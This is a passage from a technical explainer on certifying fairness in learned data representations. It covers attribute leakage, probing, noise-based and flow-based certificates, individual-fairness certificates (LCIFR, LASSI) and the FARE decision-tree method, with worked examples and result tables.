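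The theorem holds when records can take only a limited number of values, as in a table of whole-number ages, working hours and job categories. Almost all weights then keep all possible records distinct, including those of people outside the dataset. The exceptions include some useful encoders, such as one that gives a column a weight of exactly zero.

### Finite precision, ReLU and noise

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In theory a sigmoid never reaches 1, but a computer returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17 in single precision and about 37 in double precision, so all records beyond that point get the same value. Elsewhere, rounding removes very little information. A single-precision number between 0.5 and 1 can take about 8.4 million values, enough to give everyone in the Adult dataset a different one.

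With values as coarse as on/off, by contrast, eight neurons have only 256 possible outputs, so most of Adult's 30,000 training records must share an output with other records. Sharing makes it possible to hide the protected attribute, but the fairness penalty is still needed, because a single neuron that switches on for women and off for men would reveal everyone's sex.

The theorem does not cover ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, so Cerrato and colleagues reran the DebiasClassifier with ReLU in place of tanh. AutoML could still recover the attributes, and its AUC stayed roughly constant as γ rose. NVP leaked on every dataset, although it also falls outside the theorem's assumptions because setting a variable to zero merges records. The theorem therefore can't fully explain the leaks.

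This may be partly because mutual information is hard to optimize directly. With discrete data and no noise, it changes only when records merge or separate. A small change in the weights usually does neither, so the gradient is zero. Training therefore has to use a substitute, such as an adversary's loss or a distance between groups. An encoder can lower the substitute by moving the groups very close together without merging them.

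The column from earlier was 0.5000 for every man and 0.5001 for every woman. If the encoder adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total variation distance between the two groups drops from 1 to 0.004, and it falls smoothly as the two values move closer. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe networks with noise in every neuron for a similar reason, which is that the information then depends on the weights.

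### Information that is present but hard to learn

Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may do worse on Z than on X even when both contain the same information, because people from different groups are closer together in Z. The theorem is therefore compatible with almost any result AutoML could have produced. This makes the experiment weak evidence for the theorem, but the leaks are real whether or not the theorem explains them.

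Researchers who probe language models ran into the same difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as estimating mutual information. Under that definition and mild conditions, a model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so there seems to be nothing to measure. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes measuring how much a predictor can learn from a limited amount of data. Processing the data can increase this quantity, just as it can increase the usable information described in the previous section.

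The information in the population determines how unfair a classifier could be at worst, but what ordinary models can learn from a realistic number of records is a better guide to how unfair a bank's classifier might be by accident.

### Linear and neural probes in 2026

The strength of the probe can completely change the test result. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) divide a network's output columns into two sets. The classifier uses only the first set, the Fair Space, which training pushes towards independence from the protected attribute. The second set collects the information about the attribute. They then train a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers as probes on the Fair Space.

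| Data and protected attribute | Guessing | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces, gender (four tasks) | 50% | 50–64% | 89–97% |
| Adult, gender | 50% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| Photos of faces, race (three groups) | 33% | 48.9% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS, gender and age combined (four groups) | 25% | 25.3% | 35.2% |

All figures are balanced accuracies. In the first row, the Fair Space comes from features of CLIP, a pretrained image model. A producer who tested COMPAS with only the linear probe would conclude that the attribute was gone.

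On Adult, the neural probe scored 78.5% on the Fair Space, almost as high as the 79.1% it scored on the output of an ordinary network with no fairness training. The method's own classifier had a parity gap of just 0.010, but the probe's score means another classifier using the same columns could have a gap of 0.57. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge the leak. Their theoretical bound covers only linear classifiers, and it limits differences in average scores rather than decisions.

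A Fair Space trained on CLIP features, with high cheekbones as the known label, nevertheless helped a consumer with a new task. A new linear classifier, fitted on the frozen Fair Space to predict whether the person looked young, had a parity gap of 0.091, compared with 0.214 for the same procedure without fairness training. But the neural probe identified gender from that Fair Space 97.2% of the time, so a consumer who wanted to discriminate could have produced a gap of 0.94.

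*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports a large drop in how well a probe could recover the protected attribute. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The paper's model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen column as the protected attribute. A second output is trained to predict that attribute, but its training signal is reversed before reaching the shared part of the network, so the shared part learns to make the prediction harder.

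On income records from Alabama, the AUC for predicting the protected attribute, averaged over gender, race and age, was 0.783 from the raw data, 0.746 from the embeddings of a comparable model without fairness training, and 0.542 from FairTFM's embeddings at the highest fairness weight. An AUC of A implies that some cut-off on the probe's score has a parity gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The worst gap is therefore at least 0.29 for the comparable model and 0.04 for FairTFM, though either could be larger.

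The probe's strength is also unclear. The paper describes it as linear but names XGBoost, which is not linear, as the probing model. If it was linear, the results on faces show how much it could have missed. If it was XGBoost, it was trained on at most about 1,900 records of 192 numbers each. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more training data, so a failure on a small sample may be due more to the sample's size than to the representation.

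### When a probe fails

A successful probe proves that the representation contains a usable difference between groups, but a failed one shows only that one kind of predictor, with a certain amount of data and training, did not find such a difference.

In tests of image classifiers, *FairNVT* (2026) found that increasing an attacker's network from 3 to 10 hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. This suggests that a deeper network of the same kind would not find much more, but a different kind of predictor might. AutoML tries several kinds, so its failure is better evidence that a consumer would also fail, especially one who uses the same standard tools. On the German credit data, however, AutoML has only 1,000 people to learn from, and a consumer may have many more.

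The producer also has to probe everything it releases. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes a test for patients' recorded race in the vectors that a language model produces from medical records. The test covers the vector that the method is meant to clean, as well as vectors made by averaging over words or layers, in case the method removed the information only from the first.

Failed probes, however many, don't amount to a certificate. Suppose the numbers in the earlier example, odd for group 0 and even for group 1, run up to a million. Given 20,000 records, standard trees, neural networks and linear models would probably predict the group no better than chance, since nearly every number in the test set is new and nearby numbers don't help. A bank using this representation is unlikely to discriminate by accident, but the worst parity gap is still 1. To rule out such a gap, the producer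 needs to know how the encoder distributes each group's values, which can't be learned from a probe's score.

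## Certificates that rely on added noise or known densities

Adding a type of probe that catches the odd and even numbers would still miss most of a leak that has no pattern. Suppose an encoder gives each person one of a million equally common values, and a coin toss for each value decides the group of everyone who has it. The value reveals the group, so the worst parity gap is 1. A producer with 20,000 records has seen at most 2% of the values, and these carry no information about the rest. For at least 98% of new people, any predictor trained on those records can only guess the group.

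If no two people in the sample share a value of Z, no calculation can tell the producer whether the worst gap is 1 or 0, because the sample looks just as it would if group membership had nothing to do with Z. To certify anything, the producer has to restrict the encoder or know more about the population than the sample shows.

### When a sample is enough

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, turned this argument into a theorem. They measure how finely an encoder separates people by the chi-squared mutual information between the features X and the representation Z:

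I_χ²(X; Z) = average of [P(z | x) / P(z) − 1]²,

where the average runs over people x and, independently, over values z drawn from the population. For an encoder without randomness that has K possible values, it is exactly K − 1. That makes 2 for a three-value representation and 999,999 for the million values.

The theorem compares the true worst gap with the gap that a predictor trained on n records achieves on new people. Whatever the predictor, there is a population for which the expected difference is at least

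(1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ.

With 20,000 records, this is 0.98 for the million values and practically zero for three. A one-to-one encoder on continuous data can have infinite chi-squared information, in which case the difference can be arbitrarily close to 1, however many records the producer has.

In the other direction, the expected difference for a suitable predictor is at most

2√(I₀/n₀) + 2√(I₁/n₁),

where I₀ and I₁ are the chi-squared information within each group and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records. The error therefore shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

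Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that certification from a finite sample is possible if and only if the chi-squared mutual information is finite. They proved the "only if" direction just for deterministic encoders and conjecture that it holds for randomized ones. That direction also concerns the worst possible population, and a finite sample can still work well for other populations.

One of the paper's own examples shows this. Value i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), a coin toss assigns each value to a group, and the chi-squared information is infinite. Half of all people have the first value and a sixth have the second. A sample of 1,000 records includes the values of about 97% of people, so a simple lookup table would detect a gap close to 1. The paper states, however, that no predictor trained on a finite sample would detect any gap.

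### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in Z so that the chi-squared information is finite for every population. The noise makes the output distributions of similar people overlap, so the producer can also use each record in the sample to learn about its neighbours.

The noise also makes the optimal adversary easy to approximate, because the producer knows its exact shape. The estimated density for a group is the average of the bell curves centred on the encoder's outputs for that group's records. The auditor, as they call their predictor of the protected attribute, picks the group with the higher estimated density at z. If no output of the encoder is longer than r, the auditor's expected shortfall from the true worst gap is at most

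2 exp(r²/(2σ²)) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

The bound does not depend on the number of columns in Z, but it rises steeply with the ratio of r to σ. With 10,000 records per group, it is 0.07 if r equals σ, 0.30 if r is twice σ, and 3.6 if r is three times σ. The last value is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.07 at that ratio would take about 3,000 times as many records.

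Noise alone doesn't hide the protected attribute. If the encoder put everyone in group 0 at −σ and everyone in group 1 at σ, the noisy representation would still allow a gap of 0.68. Training therefore minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the estimated worst gap. The producer can calculate the penalty by sampling from the bell curves, without training an adversary.

The bound limits the average error over all the samples a producer might have drawn. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) object in *FARE* that such a bound gives no assurance about the one sample the producer has, so it fails one of their requirements for a practical certificate. They are right about the theorem as stated, but this can be fixed. Replacing one record barely changes the estimated densities, so a standard concentration inequality turns the average margin of 0.07 into one below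 0.2 that holds for 95% of samples.

The size of the noise is a more serious problem. Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015 to compare accuracy on Adult. With about 34,000 training records, their bound is below 1 only if no output is longer than about 0.04. Training for good reconstruction pushes outputs further apart than that, so any confidence in the figures from such an encoder has to come from tests.

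### How well the noisy certificates held up

The tests compared the auditor's estimate with the gap that a newly trained network achieved on fresh data. One dataset consisted of two slightly shifted spiral sheets in three dimensions, one per group. The other contained small images of shapes, and the protected attribute was the type of shape. The figures are medians of 100 runs.

| Data | Method | Auditor's estimate | Gap found by a new network |
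|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals | Adversary with group-averaged loss, as in LAFTR | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Spirals | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Adversary with group-averaged loss, as in LAFTR | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Noise made the estimates much more reliable. Still, in both noisy rows the new network found a larger gap than the auditor had, so these estimates were not upper bounds. On the spirals, the estimate exceeded the gap of every network tested once the noise variance was above 0.1. However, the reconstruction error there was 1.19 with noise, compared with 0.09 and 0.02 for the adversarial methods. On the shapes, all three methods had the same error.

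Results on Adult and Heritage Health, with gender as the protected attribute, followed the same pattern. With little noise, the auditor underestimated the gaps of new networks, and with enough noise, its estimate exceeded all of their gaps. Income predictions on Adult were less accurate than those of the adversarial methods when the parity gap was small, and more accurate when it was large.

### Fair normalizing flows

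Noise makes an unknown density easier to estimate. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) instead assumes that the producer already knows the densities of the original records in each group, and uses an encoder that lets the producer calculate the densities of Z from those densities.

A normalizing flow is a neural network built from invertible steps. Using a single flow for everyone would be pointless because, as *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) notes, invertible transformations don't change mutual information. Balunović and colleagues therefore use one flow for each group, f₀ and f₁. Although each flow is invertible, a person from group 0 and a person from group 1 can have the same z.

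In their illustration, each person is described by two numbers. Group 0 clusters around the points (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), so the second number reveals the group. The label is positive when the two numbers have the same sign. If the encoder leaves group 0 alone and reverses both signs for group 1, the two groups have identical distributions, and the label is positive exactly when the first number of the representation z is positive. This representation is perfectly fair and allows almost perfect predictions. In 100 runs on this problem, adversarial training rarely hid the group.

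The encoder needs each new person's group to pick the right flow. Each flow is invertible, so a consumer who has both flows and learns someone's group from another source can recover that person's whole original record.

To find the density of Z in group s, the producer runs the flow backwards and corrects for stretching:

p_Z,s(z) = p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) × |det(∂f_s⁻¹/∂z)|.

The determinant measures how much the inverse flow expands a small region around z. Suppose group 0's test scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and group 1's follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Let f₀ leave scores unchanged and let f₁(x) = (x − 4)/2. At z = 0, the inverse of f₁ gives a score of 4, where the density of group 1's scores is 0.1995. The inverse doubles distances, so group 1's density at z = 0 is 2 × 0.1995 = 0.399, the same as group 0's. The two densities agree at every other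 z, so even the optimal adversary can only guess the group.

When both densities are known, the optimal adversary picks the group whose density is higher at z. The producer draws people from each group, encodes them, and records how often this adversary answers "group 1". The difference between the two groups' rates estimates the total variation distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, with about 22,000 draws per group, the true distance is at most 0.02 above this estimate, with 95% confidence.

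Training can't minimize the distance directly, because the adversary's yes-or-no answers have no useful gradient. It minimizes

γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ) × prediction loss,

where L₀ is the average of ln p_Z,0(z) − ln p_Z,1(z) over people in group 0, and L₁ is the reverse for group 1. These are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two groups. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most half the square root of their sum, so a sum of 0.04 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1.

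Records made up only of categories can be matched without a neural network. Balunović and colleagues proved that the best one-to-one matching pairs the most common record in group 0 with the most common in group 1, the second most common with the second most common, and so on. In the three-value example, this pairs group 0's first value with group 1's third, since both have probability 0.5, and the distance drops from 0.30 to 0.

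It can also make the data useless. With the repayment rates from the earlier loan example (none, half and all for the three values), half the people at every new value would repay, so the new values would not help a lender predict who will repay. To limit this, the method can match only records with the same predicted label, and choose at random between the two matchings.

### Results, and the problem of the input density

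On Adult, the flows gave a much lower limit on what an attacker could recover than the adversarial methods had achieved.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Adversary of the type used in training | Stronger attack | Calculated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
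| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

The maximum of 61.1% corresponds to a parity gap of 0.22, and the attack at 59.6% implies a gap of at least 0.19 is possible, so the bound is tight. But it is not very strict, since a perfect predictor of income on Adult has a gap of about 0.2.

On Heritage Health, one classifier's gap fell from 0.39 to 0.08 while its accuracy fell by 3.9%. Encoders trained to predict the Charlson index were also used for two new tasks. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% on one and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% on the other. The distance between the groups fell from 0.99 to 0.31. On Communities and Crime, where the label depends strongly on a community's racial make-up, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

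All these bounds are exact only for the densities the producer assumes, and in the experiments those densities were estimated from data. Balunović and colleagues proved that if each group's estimated density is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation distance, the true worst-case gap exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But they note that computing ε is often intractable.

With the odd and even numbers, a standard density estimator would smooth both groups into the same flat curve. An encoder that changed nothing would then get a calculated distance of about zero, although the worst gap is 1. Each estimate is off by 0.5, so ε is 1 and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. According to Jovanović and colleagues, high-confidence density estimation is possible only under restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the density can change.

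Balunović and colleagues checked their estimates by training neural networks to predict the protected attribute from real encoded records, and none of these attacks exceeded the calculated maximum. This is reassuring, but a certificate was supposed to make evidence from failed attacks unnecessary. They also dropped columns to make estimation easier, keeping seven categorical columns of Adult. On Heritage Health, dropping columns reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% before any fairness training.

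As a remedy, they propose that regulators set rules for density estimation and that industrial partners carry it out. They acknowledge that the harm from poor estimates is largely unexplored, particularly for records with many columns.

### Certificates for similar people

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduces LCIFR, a system that lets producers certify individual fairness as well. The regulator first defines which people count as similar. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by no more than 0.3 standard deviations in any numerical column. On the Adult dataset, that allows an age difference of about four years.

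The producer trains the encoder to place similar people close together by repeatedly searching for a similar person whom the encoder places too far away and correcting the encoder. Training can't guarantee this, so the producer then calculates, for each person, the largest difference ε in any column of Z between that person and anyone similar. There are infinitely many possible similar people, but with a ReLU network and a rule of this kind, a mixed-integer linear program finds the exact maximum.

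The consumer receives z and ε and tries to prove that its classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box that extends ε from z in every column. If the proof succeeds, everyone similar to the person z represents gets the same decision as that person. The consumer doesn't need the original record or the regulator's rule.

The proof is short for a linear classifier, because its score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the person's score is 0.5 and the classifier approves positive scores. If ε is 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.3, so the approval is certified. If ε is 0.2, it could fall by 0.6, so the proof fails. The person may still be treated fairly, because the box also contains points that no similar person maps to.

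The next table gives results on test data for rules that ignore certain categories (such as race or gender) and allow small numerical differences. It compares these results with those of an encoder trained only for accuracy.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary encoder | Certified, LCIFR | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
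| Communities and Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Heritage Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

A useless classifier can have a high certified rate, since one that gives everyone the same answer is certified for everyone. On the German credit data, 71% of the people in the test set are good risks, so always answering "good" would have been more accurate than LCIFR, which was 70% accurate. Ruoss and colleagues also tested the Heritage Health representation on five new tasks, with certified rates from 86.1% to 98.4%. On the task with the highest rate, the classifier's accuracy was 72.4%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 72.5%.

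A useful classifier can't be certified for every possible person if the similarity rule allows small numerical differences. A chain of small steps connects any two applicants with the same categories, so if no step changed the decision, all applicants with those categories would get the same decision. When the rule ignored only categories, LCIFR certified everyone in four of the six datasets.

These certificates cover one person at a time. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes this limit and, in a retest, measures the share of people treated consistently. That share was 100% on three datasets, but on Law School it was 51.1%, up from 25.6% with ordinary training, and 2,191 people were still treated unfairly.

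Unlike a bound on the total variation distance, this guarantee requires the consumer's cooperation. On Heritage Health, with a small neural network as the downstream classifier, 70.8% of people got certificates when the consumer trained the network to withstand small changes in Z, and 34% did otherwise. A consumer who wants to discriminate can skip the proof. Even if everyone in the data has a certificate, the parity gap can take any value. Suppose everyone in group 0 earns $30,000, everyone in group 1 earns $100,000, and people count as similar when their incomes are within $1,000 of each other. A lender with a cut-off at $60,000 then treats all similar people alike but has a parity gap of 1.

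### Faces and other images

LCIFR's rules compare columns, which doesn't work for photographs because making a face slightly paler changes thousands of pixels. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) defines similarity with Glow, a normalizing flow that turns images into lists of numbers and back. Its system, LASSI, subtracts the average list for faces without pale skin from the average for faces with it, which gives a direction for paleness. Moving a face's list a limited distance either way along this direction produces faces that should differ only in paleness, and LASSI counts all of them as similar.

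Exact proofs would take too long for networks of this size, so both parties use random noise.

1. The producer shifts the face at random along the line thousands of times, encodes every version, and releases the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. A theorem then gives a distance d such that, with 99% confidence, every similar face has its centre within d.
2. The consumer adds noise to the released centre 100,000 times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets at least a share p of the votes, the answer stays the same within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 2.5 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 5. This holds with 99.9% confidence.
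3. If d is smaller than the radius, all similar faces get the same answer, with at least 98.9% confidence.

Peychev and colleagues tested this on smile detection in 312 photographs of celebrities. For skin tone, the certified share rose from 0.6% with ordinary training to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When faces could differ in skin tone, age and blond hair together, the certified share rose from 0% to 86.5%. On seven tasks that the encoder had not been trained for, it was between 80.4% and 96.0%. With larger images, the certified share for skin tone was only 70.6%.

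The rise in certificates from 0.6% to 98.0% overstates how much people's treatment improved. With ordinary training, the classifier already gave 78.4% of faces the same answer as their palest and least pale versions, and LASSI raised this to 99.6%. Most of the rise in certificates came from making fair treatment provable.

The certificates also depend on how Glow represents a paler face. If pale skin tends to appear with particular make-up or lighting in the training photographs, moving along the line may change those too. Some faces that a human observer would call similar may lie off the line, and the certificates don't cover them.

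## FARE: a certificate from a finite sample

A data producer with 20,000 records could certify an encoder with ten possible outputs, but not one with a million. Jovanović and colleagues built FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) on this idea. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same record. The producer takes people the tree was not trained on and counts how many from each group land in each cell. It uses these counts to calculate a limit on the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier, without the added noise or known densities that earlier certificates needed.

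### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a practical certificate.

- **High probability.** The bound holds, with stated confidence, for the sample the producer has. A bound on the average over all possible samples does not qualify.
- **Finite sample.** The bound holds for a fixed number of records. LAFTR and FCRL fail here, because they rely on approximations of unknown quality.
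- **Distribution-free.** The bound assumes nothing about the shape of the population. One earlier method fails because its certificates hold only if the records follow a mixture of bell curves.
- **Model-free.** The bound covers every downstream classifier. Guarantees for linear models or kernel models fail.
- **Empirically tested.** On a realistic dataset, the calculation gives an actual number below 1.

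The last requirement is needed because "the gap is at most 1" is always true and meets the other four. Most earlier papers proved a theorem but never calculated a certificate from it. According to Jovanović and colleagues, no earlier method met all five requirements.

Passing requires little, since a certificate of 0.9 would be enough, and Jovanović and colleagues call the list a sanity check. The certificate is also "distribution-free" only in a limited sense, because the producer still has to assume that its records are independent draws from the population that consumers will make decisions about.

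### An encoder with few outputs

A restricted encoder gives each person one of k possible values, z₁ to zₖ. The producer can then compute the worst parity gap from each group's probability of receiving each value alone. A sample of size proportional to k/ε² is enough to learn a distribution over k values to within total variation distance ε, as *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) explains. If the number of possible values is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution, according to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020).

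Such an encoder also falls outside the theorem on one-to-one networks, as Cerrato and colleagues note.

Jovanović and colleagues say that the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues does not fit their definition, because it assigns people to prototypes at random. Their calculation would still work for that method, as long as consumers receive only the one prototype drawn for each person. The calculation needs independent pairs of a value and a group, but the encoder may pick the value at random.

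### The fair decision tree

FARE needs a restricted encoder that keeps useful information while hiding the protected attribute. It uses a classification tree, which starts with everyone in one node and repeatedly splits a node in two by testing one column, such as whether a person is older than 24. The final nodes, called leaves, are the cells.

An ordinary tree picks the split that makes the labels in each new node as uniform as possible. It often measures this by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with a positive label. The impurity is 0 if everyone in the node has the same label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly divided. FARE adds a term for the protected attribute:

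FairGini = (1 − γ) × Gini of the labels + γ × (0.5 − Gini of the groups).

The tree minimizes the average of this criterion over the two new nodes, weighted by their sizes. A higher γ puts more weight on fairness.

Suppose a node contains equally many people from two groups, and half of the people have a positive label. One split produces two equal halves. In the first, 80% of the labels are positive and 70% of the people are from group 0; in the second, these figures are 20% and 30%. This split has a label impurity of 0.32 and a fairness penalty of 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. Another split produces equal halves with 70% and 30% positive labels and an even mix of groups in each, so its label impurity is 0.42 and its penalty is zero. The tree uses the fairer split when γ is above about 0.56.

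Jovanović and colleagues say the added term pushes each leaf towards an even mix of the groups. If the groups differ in size, each leaf should instead match their shares of the population, and the formula does push the tree that way. When a node is split, the group shares in the two new nodes must average out to the original node's share, and the weighted penalty is lowest when both keep that share.

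Splitting a categorical column, such as occupation, one category at a time would take many splits and produce many cells, which loosens the certificate. A split can instead divide the categories into any two sets, but even ten categories allow 511 such divisions. A standard shortcut sorts the categories by their share of positive labels and considers only the nine places to cut the sorted list. This doesn't account for fairness, so FARE also tries orderings that mix categories with different group compositions, though there is no proof that these orderings include the best split.

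Once the tree is finished, FARE represents each leaf by the median of every numerical column and the most common value of every categorical column among the leaf's training examples. The representation therefore has the same columns as the original data, and people can read it. In one six-leaf tree for incomes across the United States, one leaf held everyone older than 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Classifiers trained on those six leaves were 75.1% accurate with a parity gap of 0.005.

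### Calculating the certificate

The worst parity gap is 2 BA\* − 1, where BA\* is the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy. With k cells, Bayes' rule turns this accuracy into a sum over cells:

BA\* = Σ P(zᵢ) × max[α₀ P(S = 0 | zᵢ), α₁ P(S = 1 | zᵢ)],

where α₀ is 1 divided by twice group 0's share of the population, and α₁ is the same for group 1. In each cell the adversary guesses the group that is overrepresented there. In the three-value example both α's are 1, and the sum is 0.35 × 0.714 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.714 = 0.65.

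The producer doesn't know these probabilities, so it replaces each with a limit that is very likely to hold. Across all the steps, the chances of error add up to 5%.

1. **Group shares, from the training set.** The producer counts the members of each group and calculates upper limits on α₀ and α₁, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. **The mix in each cell, from the validation set.** For each cell, the producer finds the highest plausible share of each group, multiplies it by the limit on that group's α, and keeps the larger result, tᵢ. The total chance of error over all cells is 4%.
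3. **The weighted sum, from the test set.** The producer looks up tᵢ for every person in the test set, takes the average, and adds a margin for sampling error. The result, S\*, has a 0.5% chance of being too low.
4. **Conversion.** The certificate is T\* = 2S\* − 1.

Steps 1 and 2 use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain every population share reasonably compatible with an observed count. If 70 of 100 people in a cell belong to group 0, the 95% interval for group 0's share runs from 0.60 to 0.79. These intervals use the exact binomial distribution, so they also hold for small cells. With k cells, there are 2k limits, and each could be wrong. The chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so the producer allows each limit an error probability of 0.04/(2k).

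Step 3 uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to fall below its true value. With n people in the test set, the margin is

(largest tᵢ − smallest tᵢ) × √(ln(1/0.005) / (2n)).

The validation set must be separate from the training set because the tree picked splits that looked fair for the people it was trained on, so the cells would seem better mixed among those people than they are in the population. Step 1 can reuse the training set, since the groups' overall shares don't depend on the tree. Step 3 needs a third set because Hoeffding's inequality requires limits tᵢ that don't depend on the people being averaged.

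### The three-value example

Suppose the validation and test sets each contain 3,000 people, the producer knows that the groups are equally large, and the shares in both samples match the true ones. Step 1 is then unnecessary, and step 2 can have an error probability of 4.5%, or 0.75% for each of the six limits. If we approximate the intervals with bell curves, each limit is 2.43 standard errors above the observed share.

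| Value | People in the validation set | Share of the larger group | Upper limit tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,050 | 0.714 | 0.748 |
| Second | 900 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Third | 1,050 | 0.714 | 0.748 |

The average of the limits in the test set is 0.686, and Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.006. This gives S\* = 0.692 and a certificate of 2 × 0.692 − 1 = 0.38. The certificate exceeds the true worst gap of 0.30 by 0.08, of which 0.07 comes from uncertainty about the cells and 0.01 from the sum. With only 3,000 held-out people, split equally between the two sets, the certificate would be 0.42.

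If the producer did not know the group shares and had to estimate them from 3,000 training records, the certificate would rise from 0.38 to 0.46. With 100,000 records, it would be 0.40. These values are higher than necessary because the calculation allows for both groups being smaller than estimated, which is impossible when their shares must add up to 1.

The margins also mean that no representation gets a certificate of zero. If Z had three equally common values with both groups evenly mixed in each, a sample of the same size would give a certificate of about 0.08.

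### More cells, looser certificates

Now suppose the encoder splits each of the three values into several equally common cells, each with the same mix of groups as the original value. A consumer learns nothing new about anyone's group, so the worst gap is still 0.30. But each cell contains fewer people, and the union bound has to cover more limits.

| Cells | People per cell in the validation set | Certificate |
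|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,000 | 0.38 |
| 6 | about 500 | 0.42 |
| 12 | about 250 | 0.48 |
| 30 | about 100 | 0.61 |
| 60 | about 50 | 0.76 |

To get back to 0.38 with 60 cells, the producer would need roughly 90,000 people in each set instead of 3,000.

Jovanović and colleagues measured this effect by limiting trees to between 3 and 50 cells. The "fair" trees had γ = 0.999 and at least 1,000 people in every leaf, and the "accurate" trees had γ = 0.3 and at least 10.

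| Maximum cells | Fair: accuracy | Fair: observed gap | Fair: certificate | Accurate: accuracy | Accurate: observed gap | Accurate: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

For the accurate trees, the certificate more than doubled as the number of cells grew, while the observed gap of the trained classifier fell. Smaller cells can raise the certificate because they are harder to estimate and because they can separate the groups better, which increases the worst gap itself. The accurate trees also kept only 10% of the training data for validation, compared with 50% for the fair trees, leaving fewer people to count in each cell.

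Part of the looseness is avoidable, because a producer could skip the limits on separate cells and work with the total variation distance directly. It would calculate each group's share in every cell of the held-out data and take half the sum of the absolute differences. This estimate is on average at least as large as the true distance, since random errors tend to push the two groups' shares apart. Replacing one person changes it by at most 1 divided by the size of that person's group. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, then implies that with 95% confidence the true distance is at most the estimate plus

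√(ln(1/0.05) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of held-out people in each group. With 1,500 people per group, the margin is 0.045. The certificate would be about 0.35 for three cells and about 0.38 for 60 cells, where FARE's calculation gives 0.76. This version also needs half as many held-out people and no knowledge of the groups' shares in the population. It meets the same five requirements, so the numbers FARE reports probably understate what a finite-output encoder can offer.

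### Choosing among many trees

FARE took about three seconds on the Californian income data with one processor core. The other methods in the comparison took between 19 minutes and nearly an hour with a graphics card. A producer can therefore try hundreds of settings and release the tree it likes best.

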